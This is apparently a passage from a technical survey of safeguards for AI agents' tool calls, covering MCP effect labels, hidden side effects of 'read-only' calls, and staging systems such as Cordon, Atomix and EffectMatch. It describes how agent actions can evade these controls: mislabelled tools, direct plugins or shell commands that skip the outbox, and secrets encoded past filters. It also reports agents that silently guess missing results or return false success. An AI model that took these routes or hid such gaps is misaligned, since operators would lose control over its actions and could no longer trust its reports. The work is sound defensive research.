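The tool's author knows what the code does and is the natural person to label it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that supports such labels. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four: whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabeled tool counts as destructive, not read-only and not idempotent. The post describes all the labels as hints, which an application must not trust unless it trusts the server offering the tool. None of the labels records what would undo a call or whether the call can wait.

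Many authors leave the labels out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found none on 1,626 of 2,766 tools, or 58.8%.

The servers in this 2026 sample labeled either all of their tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers). Even a correct label may have no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect models to MCP tools and found that a "destructive" label changed nothing by default in 39 of them.

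The firm that deploys the agent knows more about the circumstances, such as whether an address belongs to a colleague or a customer. But its staff may overlook an effect, or the tool's author may change the tool after the staff have classified it. Atomix enforces whatever label it has, so a wrong label can release an irreversible action. Kang and colleagues warn of a similar gap in POLAR, which may approve a call if the person labeling the tool records how to undo it but misses an irreversible effect.

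A language model could do the labeling faster. Yao and colleagues had models classify tools from their source code and compared a sample of the labels with the judgments of two people. The models agreed with the people on 51 of the 56 tools the people were sure about. In the other five cases, the models labeled an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the models had a written guide as well as the code. If an agent labels its own actions in the middle of a task, a mistaken belief about the task could also make the label wrong. The release agent, for example, believes it is returning money the shop took by error, so it might well label the refund harmless. In POLAR's design, a model can draft labels, but they take effect only after a person approves them.

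### The cost of caution

Treating an unknown tool as irreversible makes sense because an overly cautious label is easier to notice than an overly lenient one. When the label is too cautious, work stalls and somebody complains, so the operator can correct it. A label that is too lenient lets the action leave the system, and the operator may see no sign of trouble until the harm appears.

But the stalled work can add up. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool ran without any enforced human approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user about each tool not labeled safe. The remaining cases would be tools wrongly labeled safe. But among tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user had to answer a question would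 rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People asked that often about harmless actions may stop reading the questions.

More detailed rules may reduce the burden. Pan and Hou counted 23 needless escalations among 1,247 calls that changed something, or 1.84%, over four weeks of use. The figure comes from one company's system and does not include risky calls that the rules let through.

POLAR shows what can happen when a system refuses irreversible actions outright. A person first writes down how each tool's effects relate to those of other tools. Before a call runs, POLAR searches these relations for an undo sequence, checks the relevant conditions against the current records and scores each step from 0 to 1:

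| How the effect can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It sends something to the outside | 0 |

Here w is the labeler's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.10 gives 0.855 and the call passes, while a loss of 0.20 gives 0.76 and the call is blocked.

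Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The team attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business. Average task scores improved with POLAR in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had been strongest without POLAR did worse. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

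Across all the runs, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 910 because it found no acceptable undo sequence and 833 because they had an effect outside the system. Most of the calls it blocked at the retailer were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request. This may explain the retail losses. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from the experiment how much damage POLAR prevented.

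Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for undo sequences. In a separate test with one model, a version restricted to exact inverses gained 0.087 points, while the full system gained 0.080. No airline tool had a recorded exact inverse, so the restricted version refused almost every call that would change anything. The two results are too close to rank, but they are consistent with a weak agent simply scoring better when something stops it from acting.

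POLAR classifies actions only by whether their effects can be undone. Atomix also classifies them by whether the call can wait. Under Atomix's rules, a customer's return would be held until the task had passed its checks, so a legitimate return would go through late instead of being refused.

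## Finding side effects in calls labelled read-only

An agent usually needs the answer to a search before it can take its next step, so systems that hold back actions generally let reads through at once. If a call labeled read-only does change something, the change takes effect before anyone has checked it or prepared a way to undo it. The business system that Pan and Hou describe treats tools in read mode as free of side effects and lets an agent call them speculatively, before it knows whether it needs the result. The system previews calls and checks their results only for tools that write. Yao and colleagues found a similar exception in VS Code, a code editor that asks the user before most tool calls but not before those labeled read-only.

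### How a read can change something

Fetching some web addresses triggers an action. Opening an unsubscribe link may remove the reader from a mailing list, opening a link in a sign-up email may confirm the account, and a one-time download link may stop working after its first use. An agent that opens such a link just to see where it leads can trigger these effects. Mail filters caused the same problem long before agents did, because they automatically fetch links to check for spam and malware. The 2017 internet standard for one-click unsubscribing therefore uses a different kind of request, which a filter does not send when it follows a link.

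Opening an email can also have side effects. Under IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail on a server, fetching the body of a message normally flags it as read, and a person who uses unread messages as a to-do list may then overlook it. IMAP has a variant of the command that doesn't set the flag, but the tool's author has to choose it. Some mail programs also send the sender a receipt, and loading an image stored on the sender's server shows the sender that somebody has opened the message.

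A query discloses its contents to whoever answers it. An agent that searches the web for a customer's name and complaint has given both to the search company, even if no record changes. How much a query discloses depends on what the model writes. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested this with ten invented customer records. A model received a record from a local tool and could then either send a message to an outside agent or stop. When the record had no label, Claude Sonnet 5 copied details from it into a message in 5 of 40 trials. When the first line marked the record as public, it did so in 37 of 40. Three OpenAI models copied nothing from unlabeled records, and copied details in 0, 5 and 10 of 40 trials when the record was marked public. These counts include only exact copies, not paraphrases.

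Reads can cost money or block other people's work. Many services charge by the request or by the amount of data searched. In a PostgreSQL database, a query that ends in "FOR UPDATE" returns rows and locks them, so other programs have to wait before changing them. When a worker fetches a message from Amazon's queue service, the service hides it from other workers for 30 seconds by default. Asking for a report may start the job that compiles it.

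These costs add up because agents read a lot. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran models on 200 conversations whose reference solutions contain 532 reads. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 reads beyond those. The extra reads were free in the simulation, but a metered service would have billed for them.

A shell command that seems only to read files can also change them. For example, "find" lists files, but with the option "-delete" it removes them. An attentive reader can spot that option, but not an effect hidden inside a script that a command runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested four coding agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as deleting source files or overwriting a configuration. In the hardest tasks, the effect was hidden behind compiled programs, build files or several layers of indirection. None of the agents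 reliably prevented the damage.

### What "safe" means in the HTTP standard

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only. A client using a safe method neither asks for nor expects a change of state on the server. GET, the usual method for fetching a page, is safe, as are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, but POST, which browsers often use to submit forms, is not.

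The definition covers what the client asks for, but the server may do more. For example, the standard mentions that a server may log the request or charge an advertiser when someone clicks an ad. If an address specifies an action such as deleting a page, the site's owner must block that action when the request arrives by GET. But the protocol can't enforce this, and a client often can't tell from the address whether the owner has complied.

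The definition also leaves out disclosure, because it covers only changes on the server. It helps decide who is to blame when fetching a page deletes something, since the client did not ask for the deletion. But it does not assure an agent's operator that a particular GET request is harmless.

### The read-only label and who vouches for it

The Model Context Protocol uses the label readOnlyHint for a tool that only reads. According to the protocol, an application that trusts the server may skip the confirmation dialog when this label is true. But the label covers only changes to the tool's environment, and a separate label covers contact with outside systems. A search tool that sends a customer's name to another company can therefore be accurately labeled read-only.

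The specification warns against trusting labels from an untrusted server, since such a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. But the maintainers' blog post notes that most applications treat a server as trusted once it is installed. If so, the warning has little effect in practice, because a user has to install a server before using any of its tools. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't believe everything you read* that the protocol does not ensure that a tool's code does what its documentation says.

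No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often readOnlyHint is wrong. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools but did not call any of them. The most common combination, on 39.9% of the tools, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open to outside systems. Most of these came from one publisher that put all four labels on each of its 44,227 tools. Without that publisher, the share falls to 7.3%. When a publisher labels thousands of tools from a template, the labels are weak evidence of what any one tool does.

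The closest measurement comes from Yao and colleagues, who calculated a figure of 5.4% for pairs of applications and destructive tools wrongly labeled safe. Including the destructive tools that their automatic search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%. Both figures combine tools wrongly labeled read-only with tools wrongly labeled non-destructive.

An operator wants to know how many read-only labels are wrong, but the share of destructive tools labelled read-only doesn't measure that. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tools are destructive, 600 are labelled read-only, and 10 are both. Then 10% of the destructive tools have a false label, but fewer than 2% of the read-only labels are on destructive tools. More of the read-only labels could still be wrong, because a tool with a smaller side effect, such as marking mail as read, would not count as destructive.

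*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) used an automatic checker to compare tools' written descriptions with their code. It found contradictions in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and at least one such tool on 35% of the servers. These figures cover contradictions of any kind in the descriptions, not the labels, so they don't give an error rate for readOnlyHint. They do suggest that tool authors often document their tools carelessly, which is a reason to doubt their labels too.

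### Showing the label to the model

A correct label helps only if something acts on it. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested whether a small model acts on such labels. Each tool in its simulated world is labelled as one of four types. A pure tool only computes from its inputs, a read tool looks at stored data, a write tool makes a correctable change, and a destructive tool makes an irreversible one. The labels are reliable because the researchers built the world around them, so the experiment doesn't test whether real labels are accurate.

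The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on office tools and tested it on an online shop it had never seen. Before training, the model made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without the user's confirmation in 547 tasks. After training without visible labels, it made 24. A version trained with the labels in the tool descriptions, and with some tools renamed, made 19, which was not a statistically significant difference from 24.

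In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych added effect labels to the tool descriptions given to eight models, without training or telling the models to use the labels. Accuracy did not change measurably. Destructive calls that the tasks did not require fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Operators should therefore enforce the labels with software outside the model.

Training an agent to make fewer calls would reduce its exposure to hidden side effects. In the shop experiment, the trained model made 0.63 unnecessary calls per task instead of 0.86, but it also skipped reads it needed. Changing a delivery address required reading the order first, and success on those tasks fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% in the trained versions.

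### Testing a call

An operator can test what a tool does before an agent uses it. The procedure below combines the comparison Kovalenko and Redchych ran on simulated services with the monitoring of outgoing traffic used in tool security studies.

1. Set up a test account with invented customers, and with mailboxes and links that the tester controls. The call may turn out to act, so it should not touch real customers.
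2. Take two snapshots of the service a few minutes apart without making the call, to see what changes by itself. Include unread flags, locks, waiting jobs, usage counters and bills. If possible, copy the database directly, because the service's own read calls might cause the very changes the test is looking for.
3. Make the call while other software records all outgoing traffic, and watch the test mailboxes.
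4. Wait until the service has had time to finish and display any change. Then take another snapshot and compare.
5. Repeat the call with the same inputs and compare both the state and the answer. A new answer, such as a message that a link has expired, may point to a change that the snapshot missed.
6. Try other inputs and starting states. One change caused by the call is enough to lose the read-only label. Run the test again whenever the tool changes.

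For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych applied the snapshot and repetition steps to 128 functions in eight simulated services. They called each function from up to 40 starting states, aiming for 20 successful calls, and also replayed 5,188 recorded task runs. They classified a function as a write if any successful call changed the state. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes made a further change when repeated. One write, the command for moving to another folder, changed only hidden state, which the benchmark's original checker does not compare. However, the agent's current folder can determine which files a later command deletes.

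Comparing snapshots still requires someone to choose what they include. The travel service's price query stores a quote that the booking call later uses. Kovalenko and Redchych excluded this quote from their snapshots, along with clock times and random-number generators, so storing it could not make the price query count as a write. An operator who wants to know whether a price query can affect a later booking would need to include the quote.

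Running a tool can reveal effects that automated analysis of its code misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) used both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code analysis worked on the two Python servers but on none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet handle JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could do no damage, worked for all nine. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) adds a traffic check to see whether tools whose descriptions suggest contact with outside services do contact them when run.

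### What the test misses

A comparison can find changes only in the state it covers. *EvoUndo* (2026), a system for agents that modify the software around them, combines snapshots with a record of what a change did while running. In each of 300 trials, the researchers left at least one real effect out of a change's declaration, and the system caught every omission. It raised no false alarms in 300 matching trials. But these effects were all within the state the system tracked, and its guarantees do not extend to outside programs or network state. If a tool runs on its supplier's computers, the operator's traffic record shows only the request to the supplier, not what the supplier does next.

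The test can also miss side effects that appear after the second snapshot. For example, a ten-minute test would miss a job that starts overnight. If a service may take up to Δ seconds to carry out a request and another λ seconds to show the result to readers, the tester has to wait Δ + λ seconds before taking the second snapshot. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) derives this waiting time for checking whether an uncertain write took place, and the same reasoning applies here. Few services publish a limit for Δ, and some offer no way to read the result back.

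The tool may also change after it has passed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to systems that use the protocol, notes that applications have no built-in way to verify that a tool hasn't changed since somebody approved it. An operator can store a digital fingerprint of the tool's definition and check the definition against it before each use. That would catch a rewritten description, but not a change to the code on the supplier's server that leaves the description the same.

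Testing leaves its largest gap with general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch any web address or run any shell command. A tester could fetch a thousand harmless pages, and the next address might still be an unsubscribe link. No number of tests justifies a read-only label for such a tool, so the operator has to limit what it can do. The operator can use a database account without write permission, a sandbox that cannot alter the original files, or a list of approved web addresses, all of which work even when the label is wrong. The protocol's maintainers recommend sandboxing or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

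### The release agent opens a link

Suppose the customer who complained of paying $480 twice had also asked the shop to cancel the subscription. The shop emailed a confirmation link, which the customer never clicked but forwarded with the complaint. At minute 8, the release agent opens the link to check that it is genuine. Its fetching tool is labelled read-only, so the 40-minute hold does not apply. Opening the link confirms the request, so the shop cancels the subscription and emails the customer a confirmation.

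When the accountant finds the billing mistake at minute 40, the company can still cancel the four held actions and restore the subscription, but it can't recall the cancellation notice that reached the customer's mailbox 32 minutes earlier.

The link leads to the company's own shop, so the company could have run the full test beforehand with an invented customer:

| What the tester compares | Before the call | After the first call | After the second call |
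|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Active | Canceled | Canceled |
| Test customer's mailbox | No notice | One cancellation notice | Still one notice |
| Page returned | None yet | "Your subscription has been canceled" | "This link has already been used" |

The first call shows that the link is not read-only. A tester who started with a used link would see no change and might label it read-only, so each test of a one-time link needs an unused one.

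The company can fix its own page by making the link open a page with a button, and canceling the subscription only when pressing the button sends a POST request. Fetching the page would then be harmless, but an agent that controls a browser could still press the button, so the company would have to hold that action. With the original link, fetching the page without the customer's login would still have canceled the subscription, because the address contained the code that authorized the cancellation.

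The company can't run this test on another firm's confirmation link. It should treat opening such a link as irreversible unless it knows otherwise, so the agent will sometimes wait before opening a link that would have had no side effects. In this case the agent didn't need to open the link. It could have checked that the link belonged to the shop by comparing its domain name with the shop's own.

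## Holding actions in a staging area until the task is checked

The company needs somewhere to keep the release agent's four actions while it holds them for 40 minutes. A staging area, or outbox, stores held actions until they are released or cancelled. It also allows a better check, because the operator can review all of a task's actions together before any of them takes effect.

### From tool call to release

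Several research systems stage an agent's actions in much the same way. The steps below mostly follow *Cordon*. The model needs no changes because the software that carries out its tool calls does the staging.

1. Intercept the call. The software stops each call after the model has filled in the details, such as the recipient and the text, but before the tool runs.
2. Run local changes in a shadow copy. The software applies file edits and deletions to a copy of the workspace. If the agent opens a file it has edited, it sees the edited version, but the real file stays as it was.
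3. Put outgoing actions in the outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the earlier results behind it, the agent's authority to send it and its current status. The agent receives a notice that the action is queued.
4. Check the whole task. Once the agent has finished, a program or a person examines the shadow copy and the outbox together.
5. Release or cancel. If the task passes, the software moves the local changes into the real workspace and sends the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the entries in the outbox.

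Shadow copies can be slow to make. Cordon copies the working folder before it runs a command, so the delay grows with the folder's size. It skips some large subfolders to save time. The file system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) copies data only when the agent changes it. It creates a new workspace in under 350 microseconds and commits a small change in under a millisecond.

In the staging system of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user reviews the changes and then commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes. Otherwise, an agent with a false belief could approve actions based on that belief.

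An entry in the outbox records only what the agent intends to do. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows. The system keeps an outside action and its result out of the official record until it has observed the result and accepted it as evidence. The company with the release agent would need a similar rule. If its accounts listed the queued $480 refund as paid, the accountant would look for a payment that had not been made.

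### Staging and dry runs

A dry run predicts what an action would do without carrying it out or queuing it. For example, a deployment tool might list the files it would replace. If the manager approves the list, the agent still has to make the real call, and by then the files or the call itself may have changed.

Some agents offer a looser kind of preview called plan mode. In the Excel version that *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes, the agent asks questions, presents a plan, and starts editing once the user agrees. This can expose a wrong assumption before the agent has done any work. But the user approves only a description of the edits. With staging, the user can inspect the edited files, and the system then releases those same files.

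The difference matters most when a call has hidden effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The agent's command mentions only the invoice, but a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data changes, also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo together. It compares the changes the command made with the approved ones, finds the extra notification and undoes both changes.

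The team tested this on three database tasks. In the faulty runs, triggers added a change, removed a row or altered a value while the agent's command stayed the same. EffectMatch stopped all 27 faulty runs, while a rule that inspected only the command let them all through. The nine clean runs completed under both methods.

In another test, the team built 38 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair had a hidden effect, but the information available before execution was the same for both. A reviewer with only that information has to approve both tasks or neither. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, approved 8 pairs and withheld approval from the other 30. Checking the results after execution distinguished the two tasks in all 38 pairs.

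EffectMatch can inspect a result in advance only if the service lets it hold that result, as a database does. For most payments and emails, the outbox holds the request instead. A reviewer can read the exact text and recipients of a queued email, but can't see how the payment service will respond to a queued refund.

The comparison also can't catch a mistake in the approval. If a manager has approved a $480 refund because of the misread billing log, EffectMatch would let a refund of exactly $480 through because it matches the approval.

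### Why Cordon judges the task as a whole

*Cordon* writes its commit rule as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

This is the rule described earlier, where T is the task, E is its outgoing actions, W and D are its local writes and deletions, and C_t is the user's wishes, the agent's authority and the policy at time t. C_t can change, so a task can stop being valid while it waits. For example, the company might withdraw the agent's authority to send email after the agent has queued a message.

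The rule applies to a whole task because a series of reasonable calls can have an unreasonable result. In Cordon's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which contain an API key (a password that one program uses with another). It then summarizes the logs and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Reading logs, summarizing them and telling colleagues are all normal, but this message may reveal the key. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss it if the agent has encoded it or split it up.

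Cordon therefore keeps a graph of which results went into which later ones. In this case, the graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. Before releasing the message, Cordon follows these links and blocks it if information derived from a secret would reach a destination without authorization.

The designers also give a more general argument. Suppose the system should release one run of an agent and block another, but the two look identical to a check. The check will give both the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them. A person who sees only a routine Slack message in an approval prompt has this problem, as did the reviewer of the 38 pairs. A more careful reviewer would still need more information.

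For the release agent, the graph would link the deployment, the refund, the email and the announcement to the billing log, so a reviewer would know where to look. The reviewer would still have to open the log to find the misreading, because Cordon stores the links between results but not the model's reasons.

### How well Cordon worked

Cordon's designers tested it on 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. In one, a routine-looking helper command also changed a sensitive configuration file. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files.

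Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while defenses adapted from existing tools stopped it in 14, detected it only afterward in 5 and missed it in 26.

The designers built this suite themselves by combining nine types of existing defense with five kinds of risk. All five kinds involve sensitive files, leaked secrets or mass deletion, which Cordon's rules specifically address. The comparison also used adapted versions of the existing defenses, not the commercial products. The perfect score is good evidence that Cordon catches what it was designed to catch, but gives little indication of how often it would stop harm in ordinary use. None of the five kinds of risk resembles the release agent's mistake, in which an agent with proper authority misunderstands a true document.

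A system could also score perfectly by blocking everything, so results on harmless tasks matter too. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference the designers treat as noise. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent scored 100% with and without Cordon.

They also timed the 45 risky workflows under different responses to approval requests:

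| Response to approval requests | Mean task time, including the wait | Compared with no Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | – |
| Approve all | 31.35 seconds | 22.7% longer |
| Approve some | 31.12 seconds | 21.8% longer |
| Reject | 23.64 seconds | 7.5% shorter |

Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. Cordon adds work, but it also cut some unsafe runs short, which saved calls to the model. The same savings are unlikely for a company whose tasks are mostly harmless. Judging from the figures, approvals added only about 12 seconds per task when the response was always to approve, but a manager who is in a meeting would take much longer.

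Another test measured how well Cordon cleans up after a bad step. The designers compared it with Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their files, in 15 trials of scripted failures. Two ordinary Git commands for undoing changes each left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue correctly in any trial. Adding Git's cleanup command fixed 12 of the 15 trials, but it didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon left no differences, and all 15 tasks continued.

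Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, compared with 11 to 22 for Git, but the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and follow-up check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. Cordon was slower overall because it does more record-keeping before anything goes wrong.

### How Atomix seals, gates and releases a task

Atomix, the system whose classes of effect determine when each tool runs, goes through three stages at the end of a task:

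1. Seal. When every call has returned or been canceled, the software declares the list of reads and actions complete. If another action arrives after that, Atomix aborts the task. Otherwise a reviewer could approve three actions and the system could release four.
2. Gate. The sealed task waits until no earlier conflicting work by other agents can still arrive. Atomix then confirms that the data the agent read has not changed, and runs any further check that the operator has supplied.
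3. Release. Atomix carries out whatever it was holding and accepts the reversible actions as final. If it aborts the task instead, it runs their undo steps in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a workflow that sent messages to a real mail and web endpoint. In 500 trials per method, something went wrong and the message should not have left:

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
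|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid trials, so Atomix did not score zero by refusing to send. Compensation did badly because a later action cannot unsend an email. Replaying from a checkpoint repeated calls that had already taken effect.

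The percentages are of limited use because they depend on which reasons for aborting a task were tested. The test used five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool, with 100 trials of each. Within each reason, a method leaked either every message or none. Compensation alone failed for four of the five reasons, or 400 of the 500 trials. With a different choice of reasons, it could have failed in 100 trials or in all 500. The test does show which failures each method can handle, and that one wrong label removes much of the protection.

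Two older transaction methods also leaked nothing once the team had written code to connect them to the email tool. Atomix's advantage over them in this test was convenience, since it took 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for one method and 30 for the other.

Atomix relies on the operator to supply a check on whether an action makes sense. In a separate test with 22 invalid actions, it released all 22 without such a check and none with one. Without a check, it would release the refund, the email and the announcement as soon as the release agent finished, since every tool had reported success.

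The team also tested how well agents recover from errors mid-task. They ran GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench and made 30% of its tool calls fail in some way, a deliberately harsh rate. A run counted as clean if it reached the right result without leftovers or duplicates. Atomix had 17 clean runs out of 30, replaying from a checkpoint had 16, and the six other methods had between 0 and 2. In a larger comparison with a 10% error rate, Atomix had 67 clean runs out of 114 and checkpoint replay had 61. In both tests, the difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay was too small to show which is better.

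Checkpoint replay did much worse when a task included a message that could not be recalled. In a simulated test that combined such messages with competing agents and the higher error rate, 65% of runs were clean with Atomix and 25% with replay. Three other methods came within three points of Atomix. When errors in the retail tasks came in bursts, 20 of 30 runs were clean with Atomix and 18 of 30 with no protection. The case for Atomix therefore depends more on its control of outgoing actions than on its recovery from errors.

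### When the agent needs the reply

Often the agent only needs to know that an action is queued, as with the confirmation email in Atomix's holiday booking. But sometimes its next step depends on the response to the action, such as a receipt number, an error message or a customer's answer.

Checking the whole task at the end can cause a deadlock if the agent needs a reply to a held action. The agent can't finish without the reply, the check can't begin until the agent finishes, and the reply can't arrive until the check releases the action.

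Suppose the release agent must also send the payment service's receipt number to the customer who complained, and must see the first few orders go through on the new version before it announces the repair. The receipt won't exist until the refund is released, and no orders can go through on the new version until the deployment is released. The agent can stop, guess the results, or ask for the two actions to be released early.

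An agent that stops may be able to do something else while it waits. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests this by telling the agent that a result is not yet available, so it must choose between waiting and switching to another task. The result in that test eventually arrives whatever the agent does, but a reply to a held action never arrives unless somebody breaks the deadlock. Stopping on a held action is therefore useful only if it alerts someone to the problem.

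Guessing is the most dangerous response, partly because the agent may not make it obvious. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examines the logs of agents that lacked information they needed. Some continued without mentioning the gap. Others acknowledged it but used an invalid substitute. Later steps could then calculate correctly and still get wrong answers because they started from the substitute. The release agent would make a similar mistake if it assumed that the first orders had gone through and wrote the announcement.

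The wording of the notice can make this worse. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that reports success without performing the requested action. A staging layer that answered refund requests with an ordinary success message would produce a false return every time. The notice should say that the refund has not happened yet.

Placeholders are a safer way to continue. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AsyncFC, which returns a placeholder immediately when the model calls a tool. The model can use the placeholder in later calls before the result is known. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels all the later calls that depend on it. On coding tasks, this made the agent 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy, so models can evidently work with unknown values to some extent.

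The release agent could write the customer's message with a placeholder for the receipt number. The outbox would send the refund first, then fill in the number and send the message. If the refund failed, the outbox would not send the message.

A placeholder doesn't help with the first orders, because the agent has to know how they went before it can decide whether to announce a repair. AsyncFC has a function that lets the model wait for the actual value, which works because the real call is already running in the background. If the deployment is held, calling that function would bring back the deadlock.

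An agent can also draft its next steps on a provisional assumption and correct them later. *Async-RBench* (2026) includes scenarios in which a late result contradicts the agent's assumption, and the agent has to redo the affected work while keeping the rest. This is reasonable if the draft stays in the outbox until the agent has had a chance to correct it.

Early release means checking one part of the task and releasing its actions before the agent has finished the rest. *MemTX* (2026), a system that controls which beliefs an agent may act on, does something similar with refunds. It blocks the refund call while the agent's belief that the customer is entitled to a refund is still tentative, and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then settle the question and try the call again before finishing the rest of the task.

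Designers of business databases faced the same difficulty with requests that needed a user's or manager's answer partway through. University of Washington's *4.4 Multi-Transaction Requests* lists these among the requests that cannot run as a single transaction. The usual solution is to split them into several transactions. *9 Queuing* (2012), also from the University of Washington, shows a scheme in which one transaction puts the request in a queue, a second processes it and queues the reply, and a third collects the reply. If a transaction fails partway, the system can undo it but not the earlier ones that have already committed.

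The release agent's task could be split into two parts in the same way. The first part would contain only the deployment. After that part was released, the agent would watch the first orders and then prepare the refund, the emails and the announcement as the second part.

The company now has to compare the billing log with the bank statement before the first release. If it waits until the end of the second part, it will already have deployed the new version because of the agent's mistake. Every early release needs a check of the events it depends on, so a task with many parts needs either many checks or one early check of the facts the parts share.

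In Atomix, the operator decides how large each part should be. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together, which is usually more than one call but less than a whole long workflow. Smaller parts make missing replies less common, but each check then covers less of the task. Cordon's Slack example shows what a check of one step can miss.

### Calls that go around the staging layer

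A staging layer holds only the calls that pass through it. If an agent has a plugin that connects directly to a mail server, email sent through it never enters the outbox. Cordon either refuses calls from tools it doesn't support or records them as violations. A record helps with cleanup but doesn't stop the email from being sent.

Shell commands are harder to control because one command can start a program that contacts anything on the internet. Cordon runs commands in a sandbox with network access blocked by default. If a tool needs the network, its traffic has to go through a proxy that forwards requests only to approved addresses. But a tool can still send an approved address something it shouldn't. A call wrongly labeled read-only can also get past the outbox, as happened when the release agent fetched the cancellation link.

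Zhang and colleagues take a stricter approach to databases with EffectMatch. Before running a command, EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could change stored data or send something out. Each route must be monitored or blocked, and EffectMatch stops the command if even one route is unknown. It repeats this check just before committing the changes. In one test, the team granted the database account an extra permission between the two checks. EffectMatch stopped all 20 runs when the second check was on, but all 20 went ahead with unchecked permissions when it was off.

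Checking the routes raised the median time for a small database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to reply. The greater limitation is that the method needs a restricted database setup where someone has registered the permitted routes in advance. Such a setup would be far harder to create for an agent with a browser and a shell on an employee's laptop.

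*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes another system for controlling what agents can do, points out that a denied call shows only that this particular call did not go through. The agent might still cause the same effect by a route the system doesn't cover. An operator should therefore keep the passwords for email and payments inside the staging layer, so that the agent cannot use those services directly.

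### When only one of two actions goes through

Even if every call passes through the outbox and the check is correct, the release can fail halfway. Suppose the company checks a different complaint, finds it justified, and releases a refund and an email saying the refund is on its way. If the email goes out and the payment service then rejects the refund, the customer has received a false promise. If the refund goes through but the email fails, the customer receives money without an explanation.

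Atomix releases irreversible actions one at a time. If the first goes out but the second keeps failing, Atomix stops retrying after a limited number of attempts and records which action went out and which did not. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no staging layer can prevent such partial releases by itself. The services would also have to support a protocol such as two-phase commit, in which each service first guarantees that it can carry out its part, and all of them proceed only once every service has done so. Databases often support this, but ordinary mail servers and most web services do not.

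The same problem can arise within a single tool call. The email to 1,200 customers is 1,200 separate messages, and the mail service could fail after delivering 700 of them.

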